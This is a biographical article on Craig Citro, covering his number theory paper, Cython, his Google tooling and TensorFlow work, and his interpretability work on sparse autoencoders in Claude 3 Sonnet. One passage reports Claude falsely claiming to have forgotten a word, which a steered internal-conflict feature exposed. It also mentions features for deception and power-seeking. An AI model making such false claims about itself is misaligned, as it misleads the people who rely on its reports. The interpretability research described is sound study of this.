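# Craig Citro: from mathematics and Google engineering to interpretability research at Anthropic

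## Mathematics, Sage and Cython

Craig Citro is a software engineer who trained as a mathematician and published a paper in number theory in 2008. Around that time he also worked on Sage, a free, open-source system for mathematical computation, and on Cython, a language close to Python whose compiler turns code into C so that it runs faster. His slides *What's Cython?*, dated 31 January 2009, list his affiliation as the mathematics departments of UCLA and the University of Washington. He and Robert Bradshaw, a lead developer of Cython, later gave an interview to Podcast.__init__, a programme about Python. By then both were engineers at Google in the Seattle area. The host treats Python 3.5 as new, so the recording dates from late 2015 or soon after. By 2024 Citro was at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and the employer listed on his GitHub profile. He has worked there on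 interpretability, research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

In the interview, Citro recalls finishing graduate school at about the same time as Bradshaw, but his university, graduation date, thesis and supervisor are unconfirmed. UCLA is the most likely place for a doctorate, since Haruzo Hida worked there and had written on the subject of Citro's 2008 paper four years before it. The American Mathematical Society's yearly lists of new doctorates, *Doctoral Degrees Conferred 2009–2010* and *Doctoral Degrees Conferred 2010–2011*, don't include a Citro under UCLA. A degree there would have come before July 2009 or after June 2011, unless the department left him out.

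### The 2008 paper on L-invariants

Citro published *L-invariants of Adjoint Square Galois Representations Coming from Modular Forms* as sole author in *International Mathematics Research Notices*. The paper concerns L-invariants, numbers that arise when a p-adic L-function has a trivial zero.

An L-function is a function of a complex variable that encodes arithmetic data, such as how many solutions an equation has modulo each prime. Its values at certain whole numbers give information about the equation that is hard to get otherwise. For a fixed prime p, number theorists also build a p-adic L-function, whose values lie in a number system where two numbers are close when a high power of p divides their difference. At suitable whole numbers, the p-adic function equals the ordinary L-value after rescaling and multiplying by a simple correction factor.

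Sometimes the correction factor is zero. The p-adic function then vanishes whatever the ordinary L-value happens to be, and number theorists call this a trivial or exceptional zero. They conjecture that the lost information survives in the derivative. For a simple zero, and leaving aside some harmless factors, the prediction is

derivative of the p-adic L-function = 𝓛 × rescaled ordinary L-value.

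The extra number 𝓛 is the L-invariant, which is hard to define without going back to the derivative. One classical case has a simple formula. For an elliptic curve over the rational numbers (a cubic equation whose solutions form a group) with the right kind of degeneration at p, 𝓛 = log_p(q) / ord_p(q), where q is a p-adic number attached to the curve and ord_p(q) counts the powers of p in it.

Citro's paper is about modular forms, highly symmetric functions whose coefficients encode arithmetic. A modular form of the kind he studied gives a Galois representation, a rule that turns symmetries of the algebraic numbers into 2×2 matrices with p-adic entries. Each such matrix ρ acts on 2×2 matrices T by conjugation, sending T to ρTρ⁻¹. The matrices T whose diagonal entries add to zero have three free entries, so conjugating them gives a three-dimensional representation, called the adjoint square.

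Ralph Greenberg had defined an L-invariant for such representations using Galois theory alone. Hida (2004), in *Greenberg's L-invariants of adjoint square Galois representations*, made the definition computable for forms that are "ordinary" at p. Such a form belongs to a p-adic family, in which its coefficients vary smoothly with a parameter x. In the simplest case, the formula in Hida's talk *L-invariants of adjoint square Galois representations* (2004) comes down to

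𝓛 = log_p(γ) · a(p)⁻¹ · da(p)/dx,

where a(p) is essentially the form's p-th coefficient and γ is a fixed generator used to set up the parameter. Greenberg's invariant is thus a relative rate of change: how fast the p-th coefficient moves as the form moves through its family.

That still left open whether Greenberg's number is the one that appears in the derivative of the p-adic L-function. *On the L-invariant of the adjoint of a weight one modular form* (2019) credits Citro and Samit Dasgupta with settling the matter for forms of weight two and above, though Citro's 2008 paper did not settle it by itself. Greenberg and Glenn Stevens had proved the elliptic curve case, but part of their argument fails for larger representations. In *On Greenberg's L-invariant of the symmetric sixth power of an ordinary cusp form*, Harron writes that Citro "suggested a way" round one such obstacle for the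 symmetric square, which is the adjoint square up to a minor twist. The argument still needed a proof that one p-adic L-function factors into a product of two others. Citro had conjectured this factorisation, and Dasgupta proved a generalisation of it in a paper published in 2016. Greenberg's prediction for the adjoint square followed as a corollary.

### Why Sage needed two languages

Citro came to Python through Sage. He told Podcast.__init__ that he first encountered Python and met Bradshaw in the same week, at a workshop where they happened to be roommates. The number theorist William Stein had started Sage, which uses Python to combine many existing mathematical libraries into one system.

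Python suited most of that work. A mathematician wants to create an object such as an elliptic curve, inspect it, compute its properties and draw it, and the Python code for this is quick to write. But many of the underlying calculations are long runs of nested loops. Citro's example in the interview is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 100×100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, and he said a small overhead on each made the whole exercise pointless. C has almost no such overhead, but connecting C code to Python by hand means learning a large and difficult programming interface.

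Greg Ewing's Pyrex, first released in 2002, already translated Python-like code into C. From 2006, Sage's developers extended their own copy, which they called SageX. Bradshaw recalls in the interview that a group of firemen were downloading all of Sage, about a gigabyte, to extract the five-megabyte SageX package. The developers took this as a sign that SageX had become a separate project. They and Stefan Behnel, who maintained another variant of Pyrex for an XML library, launched Cython in 2007.

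Citro worked on Cython as part of a team. His 2009 slides, from a talk he gave in Bradshaw's place, mention more than twelve developers and name Behnel and Bradshaw as the heads. In May 2009 he and Bradshaw presented Cython together at Sage Days 15, a week-long developers' meeting in Seattle. A participant called their talk "quite informative" on the blog that also carries *Cython mpmath performance* (2009). With five others, Citro co-wrote *Cython: The Best of Both Worlds*, which appeared in *Computing in Science & Engineering* in 2011 and has become the standard citation for the language. This record shows that he knew Cython well enough to teach it and write about it, but it does not link him to particular parts of Sage's code.

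Rankless' *Craig Citro*, a profile drawn from the bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists 705 citations for the Cython paper and eight for the 2008 paper. It also lists a 2009 study of oesophagitis in children that is almost certainly by another Citro, so publication counts under his name may be too high.

### From source file to compiled module

The standard version of Python is an interpreter. It translates a program into simple instructions, then reads them one at a time and carries them out. A compiler translates the whole program into instructions for the processor beforehand, so nothing has to interpret the code while it runs.

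Reading the instructions accounts for only part of Python's slowness. Bradshaw (2008) listed three further causes in *Fast Code with Cython*, a lecture at the University of Washington: Python looks names up in dictionaries, has a complicated procedure for calling functions, and treats even a small number as a full object. To evaluate `a + b`, Python has to check the type of each value, find the right addition routine and create a new object for the answer. In a loop, it repeats these steps on every pass, even if the types haven't changed.

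Cython reduces this overhead by compiling the code in stages. The programmer saves the code in a `.pyx` file, which Cython translates into C. A function of four or five lines can produce over a thousand lines of C, most of which handle differences between Python versions and operating systems. An ordinary C compiler then turns the C into a shared library, a file of machine code that a running program can load. The rest of the program imports it with the same `import` statement as before.

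Compilation alone helps only modestly. The interview puts the usual gain at between one and a half and four times, because the generated C still handles Python objects through Python's own routines. The large gains come when the programmer declares types. Take a nested loop in plain Python:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n):
            s += j
    return s
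```

The Cython version differs in three places:

```
def total(int n):
    cdef int i, j
    cdef long long s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n):
            s += j
    return s
```

The keyword `cdef` declares a C variable. An `int` is a whole number of fixed size, normally 32 bits, and a `long long` has at least 64. With these declarations, `s += j` becomes a C addition on two plain numbers. Cython creates no objects and checks no types inside the loop, and it converts the answer back into a Python integer once, at the end.

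With n = 1,000, the inner line runs a million times. For his 2009 slides, Citro timed a single loop of the same length that also added up integers. The typed version took 1.22 milliseconds, about 232 times faster than the Python version, which took 283. Loops like this are close to the ideal case for this speedup because Python spends nearly all its time on overhead rather than arithmetic.

Cython gives a smaller speedup when the arithmetic itself takes longer. *Cython mpmath performance* gives timings for mpmath, a Python library for high-precision calculation, before and after its author rewrote the core number types in Cython. The time to multiply two numbers fell from 9.04 microseconds to 0.97 at 53 bits of precision, but only from 35.7 to 25.4 at 3,333 bits, because the multiplication itself took most of the time there.

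Function calls show a similar pattern. Citro's slides compare an ordinary Python function, declared with `def`, with one that uses C's calling rules, declared with `cdef`, and a hybrid, declared with `cpdef`, that both Python and C code can call. Ten million calls from compiled code took 1.57 seconds with `def`, 0.07 with `cdef` and 0.09 with `cpdef`. When an ordinary Python loop made the calls, `cpdef` took 2.92 seconds and `def` took 2.93, because returning to Python on every pass eliminates the savings from staying in C.

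For this reason, Citro advised programmers in 2009, and again in the interview, to write the program in Python, get it working, measure where it spends its time and move only the slow inner loops to Cython. He recommended a Cython tool that displays the source as a web page and shades each line from white to dark yellow according to how much it calls Python's internal routines. A dark line may benefit from a type declaration, for example if it uses a counter that will never exceed a hundred. He added that the shading is only a proxy for running time, so ordinary profiling tools still matter.

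In one research example from his slides, the mathematician Jason Grout spent two or three days cutting a function's running time from about 150 seconds to 0.24 seconds. The function became a regular tool in Grout's group and led to at least one counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for several months.

Cython can also connect Python to existing C libraries. Citro's example was gRPC, a Google networking library that Python users access through Cython. The programmer has to write the connecting code by hand, whereas SWIG, an older tool, generates it automatically. Bradshaw thought the extra work was often worthwhile, because a library designed for C programmers rarely feels natural in Python without some redesign.

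### Optimisations that would have changed Python

Cython's developers wanted ordinary Python code to behave the same after compilation, only faster. In the interview, Citro recalled driving Bradshaw home two or three times a week towards the end of graduate school. Most of their conversations began with an idea for a new optimisation, but over the next 20 or 30 minutes they would find a couple of rare cases in which it changed what a Python program did. They would ask whether any analysis of the code could tell the safe cases from the unsafe ones, and "almost universally, the answer would be no". So they gave up the idea or made it depend on a declaration from the programmer.

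A Python integer can grow as large as memory allows, while a C integer has a fixed size. When Cython compiles `x = y + y` and cannot prove that y is small, it has to keep x as a Python object, even though the sum would nearly always fit in a C integer. A programmer who declares x as a C integer accepts the risk of overflow. The whole numbers below 100 million add up to 4,999,999,950,000,000, but a 32-bit total typically wraps round without warning and ends at 887,459,712. When Citro ran his typed function with a loop of ten billion steps, however, it stopped with an error because the limit did not fit in the counter.

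Compatibility also meant supporting everything that Python allows, which Cython did not yet do in January 2009. Citro's slide of missing features listed closures three times in a row. A closure is a function defined inside another function that can keep using the outer function's variables after the outer one has finished. C normally discards those variables when a function returns, so Cython has to keep them in an object that outlives the call. On 8 January 2010 Citro spoke about closures at the Sage seminar at the University of Washington (2010). His abstract described closure support as "just running it through its paces before we merge", which places him among the people working on it that winter. The 2009 list also included generators, functions that pause and later resume where they left off, which likewise need variables that persist between calls. In the interview Citro left that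 question to Bradshaw, "because he wrote all that code".

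## Developer and machine-learning tools at Google

Citro was at Google by November 2015, when the company's white paper on TensorFlow, its open-source software for building and training machine-learning models, listed him as an author. By 2024, he was at Anthropic. His exact dates at Google and the names of his teams are unconfirmed.

Citro and Bradshaw recorded an interview for Podcast.__init__ in January 2016, according to *Podcast Interview*, a message to Cython's mailing list (Bradshaw, 2016), and the episode came out on 19 February. Near the end, Citro said that his day job was working on tools and data-science software, in Python and other languages, and that his colleagues used Jupyter a lot.

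Jupyter is free software for writing notebooks, documents that open in a web browser and mix text, code and results. A separate process runs the code and keeps the variables in memory, so an analyst can load a large table once and try a dozen ideas on it. Google had notebook projects too. Patel, Tong and colleagues (2014) announced an early version of Google Colab in *Doing Data Science with coLaboratory*. It was built with the Jupyter developers and let several people work on the same analysis at once. Google also had Datalab, a notebook tool for its cloud services, which Citro pins on his GitHub profile. Neither the announcement nor the pin shows that he helped build these tools.

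### One BigQuery query, from script to table

His confirmed work includes client libraries, code that lets a programmer use an online service without writing the web requests by hand. BigQuery, Google's service for searching very large tables, is a good example of why people want them. One of its public tables lists about 138 million births in the United States between 1969 and 2008. An analyst who wants the number of births in each year could download the whole table, but it is much quicker to send the question to Google and get forty rows back. In R, a language for statistics, a package called bigrquery does this in a few lines:

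```
library(bigrquery)

sql <- "SELECT year, COUNT(*) AS births
        FROM publicdata.samples.natality
        GROUP BY year"
result <- bq_project_query("my-project", sql)
bq_table_download(result)
```

The name `my-project` identifies the account Google should bill. Before running anything, Google must also confirm that the user has authorized the program to act for them, preferably without the program seeing their password. A standard called OAuth 2.0 handles this with an access token, a string of characters that grants limited permission. Wickham and Bryan (2026), in *bigrquery*, explain that the package usually opens a browser, where the user signs in to Google and grants access to BigQuery. Google sends back a one-time code, which the library exchanges for an access token, which typically lasts an hour, and a refresh token for getting new ones. The library saves these credentials in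 the user's home folder so the browser doesn't have to open every time. A script that runs overnight can instead use a service account, which proves its identity with a private key.

A library called oauth2client handled credentials for Python programs. In an older Python library, documented in Google's *BigQuery Client* manual, the programmer passes in oauth2client credentials, which the library attaches to its web requests. A smaller tool, oauth2l, fetches a token and prints it so that the user can paste it into other commands, according to PyPI's *command-line google oauth tools*.

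With a token in hand, the library can write the request. For the query above, it looks roughly like this:

```
POST /bigquery/v2/projects/my-project/jobs
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
Content-Type: application/json

{"configuration": {"query": {
    "query": "SELECT year, COUNT(*) AS births ...",
    "useLegacySql": false}}}
```

Google publishes a machine-readable description of each of its services, with every request the service accepts and the fields each request needs. A program can turn that description into a library, instead of someone writing one by hand for each service. Google's general Python client does this while the user's script is running. Gregorio shows in *Python Client Library for Google APIs is out of Beta* how a programmer calls `build` with the name and version of a service and gets an object with that service's methods. For BigQuery, `service.jobs().insert(...)`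 prepares the request and `.execute()` sends it.

Citro's apitools does the conversion beforehand. It reads the description and writes a Python library as ordinary source files, with a class for each kind of message. Programmers can open and search those files, and Python can reject a misspelled field before the request is sent. But someone has to regenerate the files when the service changes.

Once BigQuery accepts the request, it starts a job and returns an identifier, since a large query may run for minutes. The library then checks repeatedly whether the job has finished, and bigrquery waits half a second between checks by default. BigQuery stores the results in a temporary table on Google's servers, but the user has to name a table for results larger than 128 megabytes when compressed.

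The last step is to fetch the rows, which come in pages. Each response includes a marker for the start of the next page, and the sample code in Google's 2013 documentation loops until there is no marker left. With bigrquery's default page size of 10,000 rows, the forty rows of the births query fit on one page, while a result of 25,000 rows would take three. The library then assembles the rows into a table and converts each value to a suitable type. R programmers face the same problem here as Cython's users, because BigQuery's integers have 64 bits and R's have 32. Unless the user asks for a larger type, any integer above about 2.1 billion or below about -2.1 billion becomes a missing value.

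### The 39 package credits

RDocumentation, an index of software packages, lists Citro as "author or maintainer" of 39 of them, but that total is a poor measure of what he wrote. Eighteen are from Google's set of Python libraries for its cloud services, which has separate packages for translation, image recognition, storage and so on. Apitools generated three more automatically. Another eleven are R packages, most of them general tools with no special connection to Google.

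One of the eleven is dplyr, a popular R package for data analysis. Citro recommended it in the podcast as a user, saying he had "used it a bit" and found his own analysis code "much less likely to be write once, read never". The index also credits him with bigrquery, whose current release names only Hadley Wickham and Jennifer Bryan as authors. He may have made small contributions to either package, or an older release may have credited him, but neither credit makes him a principal author.

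Citro's authorship of apitools is much clearer. The package's page, *google-apitools 0.5.32*, lists him as its only author. His part in oauth2client is harder to determine. In Chromium's copy of the project's history, other programmers made the later changes, and one change replaced the author lines in the source files with a list of contributors. It is therefore hard to tell from the final code who first wrote what. For oauth2l, the index entry and a pin on his GitHub profile suggest some involvement but don't show how much.

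Wickham published a new version of bigrquery in May 2026, while apitools is in maintenance mode and gets bug fixes but no active development. Google has abandoned oauth2client. According to Google's *oauth2client deprecation*, fixing the library's problems would have forced users to rewrite significant portions of their code, so the company built a replacement, google-auth, that could run beside it while people switched. The oauth2client repository on GitHub has been read-only since 5 November 2019.

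### Testing R packages on Travis

Citro also wrote r-travis, a script that let R programmers test their packages on the Travis CI service. Travis built and tested a project on a clean computer whenever a programmer uploaded a change. This catches the common mistake of writing code that works only because of something already installed on the programmer's own computer.

Travis did not support R at first, so r-travis used a workaround. According to Citro's instructions on GitHub, *Tools for using R with Travis*, developers copied a sample settings file into their project and declared its language as C, or as Objective-C to run the build on a Mac. The r-travis script then handled the R build. A second sample file added checks of the packages that depended on the one being tested, because a seemingly harmless change to a widely used package can break dozens of others.

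Citro intended to make the script unnecessary. He wrote in the instructions that the repository was a staging ground, and that the goal was for Travis itself to support R, so that the settings file would need little more than the line `language: r`. Travis did add that support. In March 2016 Posit (2016), the software company then known as RStudio, described improvements to R on Travis and asked users to mention Citro, Wickham and Jim Hester when they reported problems. By July Citro had added a notice telling people to stop using r-travis and switch to the built-in version. This is his best-documented contribution to R, although it isn't among the 39 packages. It might explain why he is listed on some of them, because a programmer who adds a settings file to someone else's package can end up in its list of contributors.

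### TensorFlow's graph

The TensorFlow white paper describes a way to write a calculation as a graph and divide it among machines. A single layer of a neural network is enough to show the idea. It multiplies some inputs x by a grid of weights W, adds a list of numbers b, and replaces anything negative with zero:

```
h = tf.matmul(x, W)
y = tf.nn.relu(h + b)
```

In the TensorFlow of 2015, these lines built a graph without doing any arithmetic. Each node was an operation, and each arrow carried an array of numbers, called a tensor, to the next operation. When the programmer asked for y, TensorFlow worked backwards to find the operations it needed and ran only those. Suppose x is (3, 2), the rows of W are (2, 1) and (1, −3), and b is (1, 1). The multiplication gives (8, −3), the addition gives (9, −2), and the last step gives (9, 0).

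Because TensorFlow has the whole graph in advance, it can split the work between machines. Suppose the multiplication runs on machine A, which has a fast graphics processor, and the other two operations run on machine B. TensorFlow replaces the arrow between them with a "send" node on A and a "receive" node on B. Machine A computes (8, −3) and sends it to machine B, which waits for that input and then finishes the calculation. The machines don't need a central controller to schedule each step. If several operations on B use the same array, A sends it only once.

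Assigning operations to devices by hand would be impractical for a graph with thousands of nodes, so TensorFlow does it automatically. In the method described in the white paper, it simulates a run of the graph, estimates how long each operation would take on each available device, including the time to move its inputs there, and picks the device that would finish soonest. Programmers can restrict the choice, for example by requiring a graphics processor.

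TensorFlow also uses the graph for training. Improving a network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and TensorFlow adds nodes to the graph to compute these rates of change. In the example, raising the first number in b by 0.1 raises the first output from 9 to 9.1. Raising the second by 0.1 has no effect, because −1.9 still becomes zero. TensorFlow can spread the added nodes over several machines like any others.

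Like Cython, this arrangement lets people write Python while compiled code does the heavy arithmetic. But errors were hard to trace because they might appear only when the graph ran, far from the line that caused them. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019 and still the current generation, runs each operation immediately by default and builds a graph when the programmer asks for one.

The white paper lists its forty authors alphabetically, so Citro's position as sixth doesn't indicate how much he contributed. A 2016 conference paper on TensorFlow's design lists 22 authors but not Citro, which suggests that he was not one of the main designers of the system that ran the graphs.

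More specific evidence comes from the files that package TensorFlow for other people to use. Google's *Dockerfile.devel gpu* lists Citro as maintainer, with his Google email address. A Dockerfile is a recipe for Docker, a system that bundles a program with everything it needs. This one starts from a version of Linux supplied by the chip company Nvidia, adds exact versions of the libraries that TensorFlow needed to use Nvidia's processors, installs Jupyter and common scientific packages, then downloads and compiles TensorFlow's source code. It saves users from having to match the library versions by hand. It also includes a small wrapper script to get round a problem with running Jupyter directly inside Docker.

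This is close to the job he described in the podcast, which was building tools for people who analyse data, often with Jupyter. The recipe builds TensorFlow 1.11, released in September 2018. This does not prove that he was still at Google then, because maintainer labels often stay in a file long after the person has moved on.

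## Joining Anthropic and finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The earliest known publication to name Citro at Anthropic is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), published on 21 May 2024. He must have joined earlier, because he did several jobs for the paper. He is not an author of the team's previous paper on the same method, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), from October 2023. He may have joined between the two papers, but he could also have arrived earlier and worked on something else. The interpretability team was growing quickly. It hired ten people during 2023 and had 17 in April 2024, according to Anthropic (2024).

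Citro has made no known public statement about why he moved, or about AI risk or regulation. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed when Fortune (2026) reported on it. A copy of the list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. Citro isn't among the names, though at least a dozen of his 25 co-authors on the 2024 paper are. His absence is weak evidence of his views, since he may have signed anonymously or later, or not signed for reasons unrelated to the proposal.

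### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, and reading the texts that make its number large rarely shows what the number means. Templeton and colleagues looked through a random sample of 50 neurons and found that a neuron was typically active in several unrelated contexts.

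The usual explanation is superposition. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they combine into words. A concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and researchers call such a direction a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

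Suppose a tiny model uses two neurons to represent three concepts. "Bridge" is the direction (1, 0), "fog" is (0, 1) and "typing error" is (−0.6, −0.8). A text about a bridge might produce the activations (3, 0.4), and a text with a typing error might produce (−1.8, −2.4). Both concepts change the first neuron's value, so that value alone doesn't reliably show which one is present.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

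A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to recover the directions from the activations. It has two layers. The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and eᵢ · x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. ReLU replaces a negative number with zero, as in the TensorFlow example above. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant list c:

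x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the tiny model, let each eᵢ equal the direction dᵢ, let every bᵢ be −0.5 and let c be zero. For the bridge text, (3, 0.4), the bridge feature is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The fog feature is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero, and the typing error feature is also zero. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). For the text with the error, only the third feature is active, again at 2.5, and the decoder returns (−1.5, −2). The three features can therefore be read separately, even though the two neurons mix them.

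Training has to find weights that do this. It adjusts them to reduce a loss with two parts, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of each direction, because the network could otherwise dodge it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very long. With λ = 1, here are three ways of explaining the bridge text:

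| Bridge | Fog | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | (3, 0.4) | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 0.16 | 3 | 3.16 |
| 2.5 | 0 | (2.5, 0) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 2.91 |

The perfect copy has the highest loss. Training favours the last row, which uses one feature and ignores the trace of fog. That row also sets the bridge at 2.5 when the true value is 3. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it significantly harmed their results.

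The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts. After training, researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having another model read them.

### Thirty-four million features

Bricken and colleagues had tried this on a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They took activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They used the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream is smaller than the lists of neurons inside the layers, so training took less compute.

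They trained three autoencoders, and many of the features in the larger ones turned out to be dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Features | Share dead | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

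The best-known feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge. To test the label, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about a thousand pieces of text on how well they matched it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature was also active on descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

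This shows what the feature goes along with, but not whether Claude uses it. To test that, the team used steering. At every token, they split the activations into the part the autoencoder could rebuild and the part it missed. They set the bridge feature in the rebuilt part to ten times its highest recorded value, added the missed part back, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the tiny model, a bridge feature with a maximum of 2.5 would go to 25, and (3, 0.4) would become (25.5, 0.4). Steered this way, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version with the feature turned up online for 24 hours, and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

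Steering is much better evidence than the texts alone, because the researchers chose the label before they saw what the feature would do to Claude's answers. But it is a crude test, because ten times the maximum is far outside anything that happens in normal use, and at about a hundred times the output was nonsense.

Some of the other features are relevant to safety. In one test, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, which was impossible because the word was still in the text it was processing. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the team set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. The team also describes features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from their existence. A model trained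 on thousands of novels will have some representation of betrayal even if it never betrays anyone.

### Citro and the code error feature

The paper's statement of who did what is unusually detailed. It says that Citro "identified and led exploration on the code error feature", and that Joshua Batson advised and helped him. This feature came from the smallest of the three autoencoders. One of the tests used a short Python function with a misspelled variable:

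```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
add(1, 2)
```

The feature was active at the misspelling. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence about walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was also active on coding errors that weren't misspellings, such as dividing by zero or calling a function with an invalid input.

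When the team steered the feature to three times its maximum, Claude responded to a correct version of the function with an error message for a fault that didn't exist. When they steered it to minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the answer that the broken function would have returned without the bug. When the prompt also included the marker for a new line of Python, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The team noted that this last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They also suspected that Claude had many other features for errors in code.

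Citro shares his other credits with colleagues. He supported Jack Lindsey and Adam Jermyn in their work on groups of features for code and lists, and helped explore ways to find features by attribution. With Emmanuel Ameisen he "scaled up the tooling to handle millions of features" for experiments on attribution and ablation, which both measure how much a feature contributes to the model's next word. Ablation removes the feature and runs the model again, so testing a million features takes a million runs. Attribution estimates the effect of all of them with a single backward pass through the model, which calculates how much a word's score would change with each activation. Suppose that in the tiny model the score rises by 0.2 for every unit of the first neuron. The bridge feature, active at 2.5 in the direction (1, 0), then gets an attribution of 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The estimate can be wrong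 because it assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one. Citro's later papers on attribution graphs build on the same idea.

He and Adam Pearce also "developed the pipeline for rendering the paper and interactive visualizations". The paper is a web page where readers can click through to individual features and the texts that activate them, and Citro made some of its diagrams interactive. This was similar to his work on tools at Google.

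According to the statement, other people did most of the core work. Templeton and Conerly are the only core contributors, and Tom Henighan led the project. Citro's part was limited, and the code error feature is the only scientific result in the paper that is clearly his.

### The engineering behind it

The mathematics of an autoencoder fits on one page, and most of the difficulty in scaling it up was engineering. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, autoencoders for small models fit on one graphics processor, while those for a commercial model had to run across several.

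Anthropic doesn't disclose how long Sonnet's lists of activations are. If they had 5,000 entries, each of the 33.5 million features would need 5,000 encoder weights and 5,000 decoder weights, or about 335 billion weights for all the features. At two bytes each, the weights would take up about 670 gigabytes, several times the memory of a graphics processor of that period. Templeton wrote the code that divided the autoencoder among processors. Each processor can hold some of the features and calculate its share of the sum that rebuilds x, but the processors then have to exchange and add up their results at every step.

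The training data was a problem too. At the same assumed length, the activations for one token take up 10 kilobytes, and those for 100 billion tokens take up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. The activations also have to be in random order, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document, and an autoencoder trained on ten thousand tokens of a cookery book in a row would adjust to cookery. No ordinary computer can hold a petabyte in memory to shuffle it. A common solution is to distribute the records at random among many smaller files and then shuffle each file separately. Jonathan Marcus built the team's shuffling system, with help from Conerly.

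### Criticism and later use

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the loss measures accuracy and sparsity, which are only stand-ins for what they wanted, and that they had no independent way to check whether a feature matched something real in the model. Their data contained no conversations like those Claude has with users. They thought they were probably missing most of the features, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and that finding all of them in every layer would take more computing power than training Claude did.

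Outside readers raised some of the same points. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* singles out the code error feature for praise but objects to names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". The critic estimates by eye, from a graph in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, that the name fits only the strongest activations, which make up less than 10% of the total. The paper argues that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is reasonable for steering, but less so for monitoring, where a weak signal might be the only one available. The critic also doubts that the method could find a specific feature chosen in advance, which a safety team would often need to do.

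Casper (2024) called the experiments "brilliant" in *EIS XIII* but thought the paper fell short of his expectations. He worried about safety washing, meaning research that makes a company look careful without making its products safer. One reader replied that it was fair to leave some tests for later, and that outsiders could run several of them but not the scaling experiment.

The most damaging evidence came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported in March 2025 on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared classifiers built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the raw activations from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on requests unlike its training data, where the feature-based classifiers did worse. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.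 Scores like those from Claude 3 Opus had also become less persuasive, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score well too.

Later in 2025, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied that such tests judged the method on the wrong task. They argued that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, but poor at acting on known ones. The 2024 paper fits this account, since nobody would have built a probe for internal conflict before seeing that feature appear when Claude claimed to forget a word. The paper also reports attempts at steering with simple probes made from a few examples, most of which failed where features had worked. DeepMind's probes had far more labelled data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

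Researchers still use the method in 2026, though they expect less of it than they did in 2024. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* calls sparse autoencoders "a core tool of interpretability" and describes collecting three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in calling them a core tool, but the run shows that the engineering has become much more routine. By March 2025, the team at Anthropic had moved on from listing features to tracing how they affect one another. That work includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), with Citro as a core contributor.

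## Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and later research

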